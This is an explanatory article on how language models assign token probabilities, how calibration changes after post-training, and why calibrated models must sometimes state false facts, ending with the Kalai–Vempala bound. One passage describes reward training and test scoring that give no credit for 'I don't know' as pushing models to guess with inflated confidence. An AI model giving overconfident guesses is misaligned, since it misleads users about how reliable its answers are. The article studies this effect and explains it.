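# Token probabilities and hallucination in language models: statistical theories and evidence

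## How a language model assigns probabilities, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They produce an answer by choosing one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong.

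Some research on the link between a language model's probabilities and its false statements is theoretical, and derives the errors from the statistics of training. Other research is experimental, and measures how well the model's probabilities show which of its answers are wrong. Both kinds use a few definitions from probability theory and depend on what counts as a hallucination.

### Predicting the next token

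The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token is usually close to a word, but the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a German title by Einstein whose 12 words break into 27 tokens. For a given context, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every token then has a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.

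Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Exponentiating them gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.5, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Probabilities for single tokens yield a probability for a whole text. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, then

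p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1}).

The sequence probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This follows exactly from the chain rule of probability. If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of an answer, and "Darwin" a probability of 0.98 after "Charles", the two-token answer has a probability of about 0.88. Conversely, any distribution over whole texts determines a distribution over continuations for every opening. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat a model as a distribution over texts and consider it statistically unimportant that the model writes one token at a time.

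Pretraining sets the network's numerical weights. A training program runs through a very large corpus, mostly web text, and at each position compares the predicted distribution with the actual next token. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to that token. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives 2.53. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

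Suppose that a certain context continues with token A in 70% of its occurrences and with token B in the other 30%. A network that gives A the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at q = 0.99. Minimising the loss thus pulls predicted probabilities towards the frequencies with which continuations occur in text. The loss does not depend on whether a continuation is true, so if a myth follows some context more often than the correct statement does, the optimal prediction gives the myth the higher probability.

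Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which trains it on instructions paired with good responses and rewards it for responses that are preferred or verifiably correct. Post-training also changes the model's probabilities, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it.

### From a distribution to a text

A decoding rule determines which token is chosen from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but this can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a two-token text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Jurafsky and Martin also note that greedy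 text tends to be generic and repetitive.

The common alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The vocabulary has a long tail of odd tokens that are individually improbable but together have enough probability to appear regularly and disrupt a sentence. The usual correction is temperature, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines as a positive number τ that divides every logit before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. The ranking of the words is the same at every temperature.

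A higher temperature makes the distribution over a single token more even, but it does not always make complete texts more varied. This is because temperature is applied one token at a time, since rescaling the distribution over all possible texts would take too much computation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example with two binary tokens. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second token's two values have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49; if it is 0, they have probabilities 0.01 and 0.99. Lowering the temperature makes a first token of 1 more likely, and the second token is less predictable after a 1. As the temperature falls from one third to one tenth, the distribution over pairs therefore becomes slightly more even.

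Each of these rules selects a single token, even when the distribution is nearly flat. A date chosen at probability 0.3 looks the same in the text as one chosen at 0.99. Anyone who wants to use the distribution as a warning of possible errors has to compute a number from it.

### Entropy, negative log-probability and sequence probability

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each option's probability times the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or H = −Σ p ln p. If the answer to a question depends on one token, and the four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their contributions are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 1.28 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 1.39 when four candidates are equally likely, so 1.28 is close to the maximum for four candidates.

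Negative log-probability depends only on the probability of the token that the decoding rule picked. It is 0.92 for the candidate at 0.4 and 2.30 for the candidate at 0.1. Entropy can change while negative log-probability stays the same. A token with probability 0.4 scores 0.92 whether it has three alternatives, as here, or a single alternative at 0.6, but the entropy is only 0.67 nats in the second case. Researchers use "token-level uncertainty" for either measure.

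Answers usually contain many tokens, and there are several ways to combine the values for each token into one score. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas. Adding up the negative log-probabilities gives the negative logarithm of the sequence probability. This score grows with length even if every token has the same probability. Dividing it by the number of tokens removes the effect of length and gives the logarithm of perplexity. Averaging the entropies at all positions also takes into account the possible tokens that did not appear.

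### Why a probable text need not be true

The probability of a sequence is the chance that sampling produces that exact string. A true statement can be worded in many ways, and its probability is divided among them. For example, an answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a sequence probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. This does not mean that the answer has a 36% chance of being correct, because the missing 5% at each step may belong to other ways of saying the same thing, such as "located" for "situated" or a comma for a full stop.

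A short falsehood can easily score higher. A wrong name made of two tokens at 0.7 and 0.9 has a sequence probability of 0.63, well above the correct twenty-token sentence. Averaging over tokens puts these two in the right order, since the sentence has a mean negative log-probability of 0.05 and the name 0.23. But averaging creates a different blind spot. Let nineteen tokens of a sentence have probability 0.99 and the twentieth, a year, only 0.2. The mean is 0.09, equivalent to a steady 0.91 per token, and the doubtful year has all but vanished into the safe words around it. (Semantic entropy attacks the problem of wording directly: it groups sampled answers by meaning before it measures their spread.)

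Linguists face a related difficulty when they use probability to study grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) analyses how grammar and meaning jointly shape the probability of a sentence. Its framework predicts that raw probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless one compares matched pairs with nearly the same meaning. Using probability to judge truth meets a similar obstacle, because a sentence's probability also depends on its topic and wording.

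### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Researchers working on summarisation then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. As models began to answer questions without a document, the term came to include statements that are false about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) accordingly distinguishes "factuality" hallucinations, which concern real-world facts, from "faithfulness" hallucinations.

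Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of test tasks, argue for a different line. They reserve the word for output inconsistent with something the model had access to, either the supplied text or the training data, and they treat falsehood about the world as a separate problem. Their examples concern the latest Summer Olympics, as of December 2024:

| Answer | False about the world? | Unsupported by the supplied document? | Unsupported by the training data? |
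|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo", from a model whose training data end in September 2023 | Yes | No document | No |
| "Cape Town" | Yes | No document | Yes |
| "Paris", when the document places the 2024 Games on Mars | No | Yes | Not at issue |

Papers do not always use the older labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination in the same way. Originally, an intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source document, and an extrinsic one was a claim that nobody could verify from that document. Bang and colleagues keep both labels but define an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data.

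Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to count only confident errors, so "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" would not qualify even if the year is wrong. By "confident" they mean that the wording expresses no uncertainty, regardless of the token probabilities. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

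Because definitions of hallucination vary, Liu and colleagues propose that whoever runs a test should state which reference decides what is true, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. To cover all these uses, a hallucination can be defined as a plausible statement, generated by a model, that is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on, as long as that source is named in each case.

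The choice of reference matters for any score computed from probabilities. A model whose training texts all name Tokyo as the latest host may well give "Tokyo" a probability near 1. The low uncertainty score is then right if the reference is the training data, but misleading if the reference is the world. Similarly, strong associations from training can make "Paris" probable for the model with the Mars document, even though the document says otherwise. A score can therefore detect hallucination under one definition and miss it under another. Agnimo and colleagues point out that when test sets define hallucination differently, differences in their results partly reflect the definitions.

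### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose that a model gives 100 of its answers a probability of 0.9 and another 100 a probability of 0.6. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 75 of the first group are right, the model is overconfident in that group by 15 percentage points. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and a well-calibrated model can still make many errors, about 50 out of 200 in this example. Testing by experiment whether a real model is calibrated requires the probability it assigns to an answer being right, which is easiest to obtain when a single token determines the answer, as in a multiple-choice test.

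Many uncertainty scores, including entropy, are not probabilities, so researchers check only whether these scores tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. For example, suppose two wrong answers score 2.0 and 0.7, and three right answers score 1.1, 0.5 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

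AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the probabilities do not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC also depends on what counts as an error. If the wrong answer with the score of 0.7 is the outdated "Tokyo", and the evaluator counts only statements that the training data do not support as errors, that answer is grouped with the right answers. The AUROC then rises from 0.83 to 1, although the model and its scores have not changed.

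## Are the probabilities accurate? Calibration before and after post-training

Accurate probabilities would determine how often a model errs. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, and a model gives four candidate answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If these probabilities are accurate, then over many such questions each candidate is right as often as its probability indicates. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable candidate, so it is wrong 60% of the time. In general, its error rate is 1 minus the largest probability.

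Sampling picks candidate i with probability pᵢ, and that candidate is right with probability pᵢ, so the chance of a right answer is the sum of the squared probabilities. Here that is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, and the error rate is 70%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Multiplying each by the original probability that the candidate is right and adding the results gives 0.33, so the error rate is 67%.

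Lowering the temperature further brings the error rate closer to 60% but never below it, because the chance of a correct answer is a weighted average of the four probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Reducing errors below 60% requires a better distribution or leaving some questions unanswered. Sampling at most doubles the greedy error rate. For example, with two candidates at 0.9 and 0.1, greedy decoding errs 10% of the time and sampling errs 18%.

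The greedy formula requires only the top candidate's probability to be accurate, which is what most experiments check, while the sampling formula requires every candidate's probability to be accurate. Suppose a model assigns four candidates probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but they are actually right 40%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Greedy decoding would still err 60% of the time, but sampling would err 74% of the time instead of the 70% its formula predicts.

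### Early tests on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran the first broad set of tests at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numerical weights set in training). The questions came from large test collections such as BIG Bench and MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. The answer options were lettered, so a model could answer with a single token.

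The study summarised its results as an expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by probability, finds the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps. The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved as models got larger and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Good calibration on a list of options thus showed that the model could compare the options, but not that it could judge each one separately.

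Kadavath and colleagues tested a model's judgements of its own answers in a separate step. After the model answered an open question, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability of "(A)" is called P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less on programming and mathematical word problems than on short answers.

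A second score, P(IK) (for "I know"), estimates the chance of a right answer before the model has written one. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a training set. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the label. The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter version performed. AUROC measures how well the score separates questions that the model usually answers correctly from the rest. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

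| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K, in neither training set) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

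In the arithmetic row, ranking carried over to the new task better than calibration did. When the model was trained only on trivia, P(IK) separated the two groups of arithmetic questions well, but its values were too far off for a good Brier score. On LAMBADA, the same model gave almost every question a low P(IK).

P(IK) did rise when the prompt included relevant text. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall preceded the question. It is less clear how much the score reflects a model's own knowledge rather than the general difficulty of the question. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on trivia questions that only one of them had answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it alone got right than on those only the other got right (0.463 versus 0.408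 for the first model, 0.477 versus 0.409 for the second). These gaps are small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration in a base model and its post-trained version. It plots the calibration of both on the same subset of MMLU, using the probabilities they gave to the letters A to D. The base model's probability for an answer generally matched how often answers with that probability were right. Post-training made this match significantly worse. It included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on human preferences between responses. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, which suggests that post-training changed the probabilities more than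 the underlying knowledge.

A simple case shows why reward can have this effect. Let answer A be right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives A the probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1. The cross-entropy loss for the same two frequencies is lowest at q = 0.7. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of the better answer towards 1, even though that answer is still wrong 30% of the time. (Test scores that give no credit for "I don't know" add a further incentive to guess.)

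The loss of calibration may be partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues also found that an RLHF-trained assistant was badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. Since temperature never changes the ranking of the options, the correction works only if training has exaggerated the probabilities by a similar amount everywhere. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can correct.

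Calibration also varied between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right on only 55% of the answers to which it gave a similar probability.

### From calibrated tokens to calibrated meanings

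In all these multiple-choice tests, a single token identified the answer. Calibration is harder to measure on open questions, because the probability of a right answer is divided among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether a base model can be calibrated over meanings, even though its training loss only concerns tokens.

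A function B groups the possible answers to a question into classes by meaning. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it. The probability of the most likely class is the model's semantic confidence, and the prediction counts as right if the correct answer belongs to that class. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its predictions are right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7.

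Training might produce this calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its token loss through a simple adjustment. For example, a model might have a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions when its top meaning is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss from choosing between the top meaning and everything else is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Multiplying the probability of every string with the top meaning by 0.643, then rescaling all probabilities so that they add up to 1, lowers the confidence to 0.6 and this loss to 0.673. The loss on the full text falls by the same 0.023, because the relative probabilities of different wordings within each of the two groups have not changed.

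Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in both directions. Let c be the semantic confidence on a question, let r be 1 if the top meaning is right and 0 otherwise, and let τ(c) be any rule that says how strongly to raise or lower the top meaning at each level of confidence. When the adjustment begins, the average loss changes at the rate

E[τ(c) × (c − r)],

where E is the average over questions. If the model is overconfident at some level, a negative τ there lowers the loss. If the model is calibrated at every level, the rate is zero for every rule. The loss is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, so no larger adjustment of this kind can lower it either. Semantic calibration is therefore equivalent to having no such improvement left to make.

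The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They ask when this improvement is easy, since a model can adjust the probabilities of meanings only by adjusting those of tokens. In the example, each possible next token needs a correction factor of 1 − 0.357g, where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token has the top meaning. If the top meaning is Paris, then "Paris" as a first token has g close to 1 and a factor of about 0.64, while "Rome" has g close to 0 and a factor of about 1. "The" could begin either answer, and with g = 0.7 its factor is 0.75.

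A network can make these corrections only if it can estimate, before the first token, how its answer is likely to end. It does not have to identify the correct answer. Such an estimate is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a problem that takes ten steps of arithmetic.

Three predictions follow. Base models that answer directly should be semantically calibrated. Post-training with a loss other than cross-entropy may destroy this calibration. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, may also destroy it, because the final answer is hard to predict at the start.

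### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematical datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They grouped mathematical answers mostly by final result, and used another language model to group factual answers by meaning.

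Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas in the multiple-choice results, larger models were better calibrated. A small model can therefore be wrong far more often than a large one and still be equally well calibrated, if it spreads its probability over more answers.

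The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed across different meanings. On GSM8K, the models with accurate predictions were also the well-calibrated ones. Most of the poor predictions came from chain-of-thought answers. The smallest model also had poor predictions and poor calibration when it answered in full sentences, as the theory would suggest. The comparison has only 15 data points, all from one model family and one set of questions, so it supports the mechanism but does not establish it.

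Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. In one comparison, the Mistral-7B base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example responses with the cross-entropy loss, while DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses with a different loss.

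An earlier paper, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found that supervised instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration and that RLHF afterwards added little. It also found that synthetic training data with an unsuitable distribution did more harm. These results can be reconciled with the later evidence, because cross-entropy training favours calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. Such training on narrow or artificial examples can therefore harm calibration on other questions.

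Supervised training can also restore calibration lost in post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on seven tasks with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also improved the calibration of DPO-trained models, both by adjusting the temperature and by further fine-tuning. Poor calibration is thus a common but avoidable result of post-training.

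### What reasoning does to the probabilities

Base models that used chain-of-thought reasoning were underconfident on the mathematical questions. Suppose 60% of the sampled solutions to a problem end in 72 and the others end in various numbers because of slips along the way. The semantic confidence in 72 is 0.6, which implies a 40% error rate. But if the most common answer is right on nearly all such problems, the real error rate of choosing it is close to zero. Post-trained models that used chain-of-thought reasoning were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder mathematical set.

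*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that take both images and text, reasoning usually worsened the calibration of a score computed from token probabilities. For InternVL3-9B, the score's ECE on visual mathematics problems rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of consistency, the rate at which sampled answers agree, in all 16 combinations of model and question set that were also tested without reasoning.

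This seems to contradict the finding for base models, since semantic confidence also measures agreement among samples. The results probably differ because the models were not equally well calibrated without reasoning. Base models that answer directly are already well calibrated, so reasoning has little to improve. Gemma3-4B-IT, a post-trained model in the 2026 comparison, had a consistency ECE of 0.521 on the visual mathematics problems without reasoning and 0.268 with it, which is still a large error.

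### Newer models and stated confidence

Many 2026 tests of leading models ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, which has the advantage of not requiring access to token probabilities. This stated confidence is itself generated text, and the theory of semantic calibration does not cover it.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was more informative in reasoning models. Its correlation with the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five such models, including GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the others. The non-reasoning models also gave less precise numbers, with 91.4% of them multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. But stated confidence can correlate highly with accuracy and still be consistently too high, and overconfidence in these tests grew as the tasks became harder.

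Calibration has improved unevenly since then. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most models were badly overconfident on proofs at the highest confidence level, but GPT-5.2's error at that level was only 0.008 and Claude 4.5 Opus's was 0.05.

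OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much better calibrated on one task than on another, so no single figure describes its calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98, while about 82% of its answers were right. In the same test, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

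### Why good average calibration can mislead

Averages can hide such differences even within one test. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of its answers to 1,000 questions, half about capitals and half about birthdays. If 95% of the capitals and 65% of the birthdays are right, 80% of all answers are right and the model looks perfectly calibrated. But someone who asks only about birthdays will get wrong answers 35% of the time, rather than the 20% implied by the model's probabilities.

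*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained with a reward that took their stated confidence into account were underconfident on an easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on two harder ones. Pooling the sets would let some of these errors cancel out. Adding a stage of supervised training before the reward-based training reduced both the underconfidence and the overconfidence, and lowered the ECE on one of the harder sets from 23.05% to 12.00%.

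Calibration on several kinds of question at once is called multicalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that their mechanism extends to it if the model can also distinguish the kinds. This was easy in their experiments because trivia questions and word problems look very different. Distinguishing questions about well-documented people from questions about poorly documented people may be much harder when the wording is the same. They also expect the mechanism to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people often write. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on that set, but they gave their models the possible answers as lettered options.

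A model can also be calibrated on every kind of question and still be of little use. For someone's birthday, it could give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. Each day would be right as often as its probability indicates, but any date the model produced would be wrong 99.7% of the time. If the model did this for everyone, its AUROC would be 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. The theorems about invented facts use weaker conditions than full calibration, and a uniform distribution can meet those too.

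A model's estimates can also be poorly calibrated but still help to rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of settling each of several open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 0.5 every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems to which it gave between 0.50 and 0.59, and 3 of the 8 to which it gave between 0.80 and 0.89. Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, but a mathematician with time to check only a few attempts would have done better to start with those given higher estimates.

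## Why calibrated models must sometimes invent facts: the Kalai–Vempala theorem

A calibrated model can be wrong almost every time, as with the 365 possible birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that, for facts that no rule can predict, a calibrated language model states falsehoods at a rate close to, or above, the share of training statements that appear only once. This holds for any network design and training method, even if the training data contain no errors.

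### A world of arbitrary facts

The theorem concerns what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Someone who has not read about this lunch cannot tell whether the statement is true. With systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, a model can learn the underlying rule and get new cases right.

The theorem starts with a large, finite set of plausible statements of the arbitrary kind. A "world" determines which of them are true and how often each true one occurs in text. The theorem treats the world as a random draw, because many worlds are possible before training and the training data rule out only some of them. For example, one could pick the true statements at random, put them in random order, and make the frequency of the i-th statement proportional to 1/i, so that a few are common and most are rare.

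The training data are n documents drawn independently from the text of this world. Each document contains at most one of the statements. Every statement in the text is true, and every true statement has some chance of appearing. There are at least e^s times as many false statements as true ones, where s is large. If there are a million false statements for each true one, s is about 13.8.

The last and most important assumption, called regularity, is that, given the training data, all statements missing from them are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. The training data therefore offer no clue about which unseen statements are true.

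After training, the model generates text without a prompt. Its hallucination rate is the total probability it gives to false statements, which in this framework are those that never occur in the source.

### Calibration over groups of statements

Kalai and Vempala's definition of calibration, unlike the one used in the multiple-choice tests, compares the model's probability for a statement with how often the statement occurs in the source. It applies to statements rather than tokens, so different wordings of the same fact count together.

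To check calibration, one groups all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency of the group's statements in the source. Miscalibration is the largest difference, over all sets of statements, between the model's total probability for the set and the set's total when each statement is assigned its group's average frequency. The theorem also holds when each group contains statements with similar, rather than equal, probabilities.

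The table shows an example with six statements. A, B and C are true, but only A and B appear in the training data.

| | Frequency in the source | Model with two groups | Model with one group | Model that only repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, seen) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| B (true, seen) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| C (true, unseen) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0 |
| D, E and F (false), each | 0 | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0 |
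| Hallucination rate | | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The model with two groups is calibrated because A and B have an average frequency of 0.40, and C, D, E and F have an average of 0.05. It cannot distinguish C from the three false statements, so three quarters of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to falsehoods. With a million false alternatives to C instead of three, nearly all of that probability would go to falsehoods. The model that only repeats its training data avoids every falsehood, but it gives A and B 0.20 too much probability in total.

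A model that matched the source frequencies exactly would be calibrated and would never hallucinate, so calibration alone does not produce falsehoods. They arise because a model cannot determine the frequencies of unseen statements from its training data.

### Estimating what the training data lack

The size of the problem depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next statement drawn from the source is not in the training data. In the example, it is 0.20, the frequency of C. Nobody can measure the missing mass directly from the training data, because it depends on the statements that are absent.

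Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next item sampled will be new while working on German ciphers during the Second World War. Their estimate is the singleton rate, the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the size of the sample. If ten training statements contain one fact four times, another three times and three more once each, the singleton rate is 3/10, so the estimated chance that the next statement contains a new fact is 30%.

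To see why this works, we can remove one statement at random from a sample of n. The other n − 1 statements lack it only if it was a singleton, so the chance that they lack it is the singleton rate. The removed statement is also a random draw from the source, so on average this chance equals the missing mass of a sample of n − 1 statements. Going from n − 1 statements to n changes the expected missing mass by at most 1/n. The argument holds however common or rare the facts are.

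In any sample, the singleton rate can differ from the missing mass by chance. Kalai and Vempala use known results to show that the difference is very unlikely to be much larger than 1/√n.

### The bound in numbers

Choose a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the world and the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

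The third term accounts for the chance that the model produces unseen statements that are true, and for a small effect of averaging within groups. The last term accounts for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose there are one million training statements, 200,000 of them singletons, so the singleton rate is 0.20. Suppose also that there are a million false statements for each true one, and that δ is 0.01. The third term is then 3 × 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0003, and the last is √(6 × ln 600/1,000,000), or about 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates at a rate of at least 19.35%, with probability at least 99%. If its miscalibration is 0.05, the lower bound falls to 14.35%.

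With only 1,000 training statements and 200 singletons, the singleton rate is the same, but the last term grows to 0.1959. The bound is 0.0038, which guarantees only that at least 0.38% of the output is hallucinated. The model may hallucinate far more often, but a sample this small is not enough to establish that. Halving the last term takes four times as much data.

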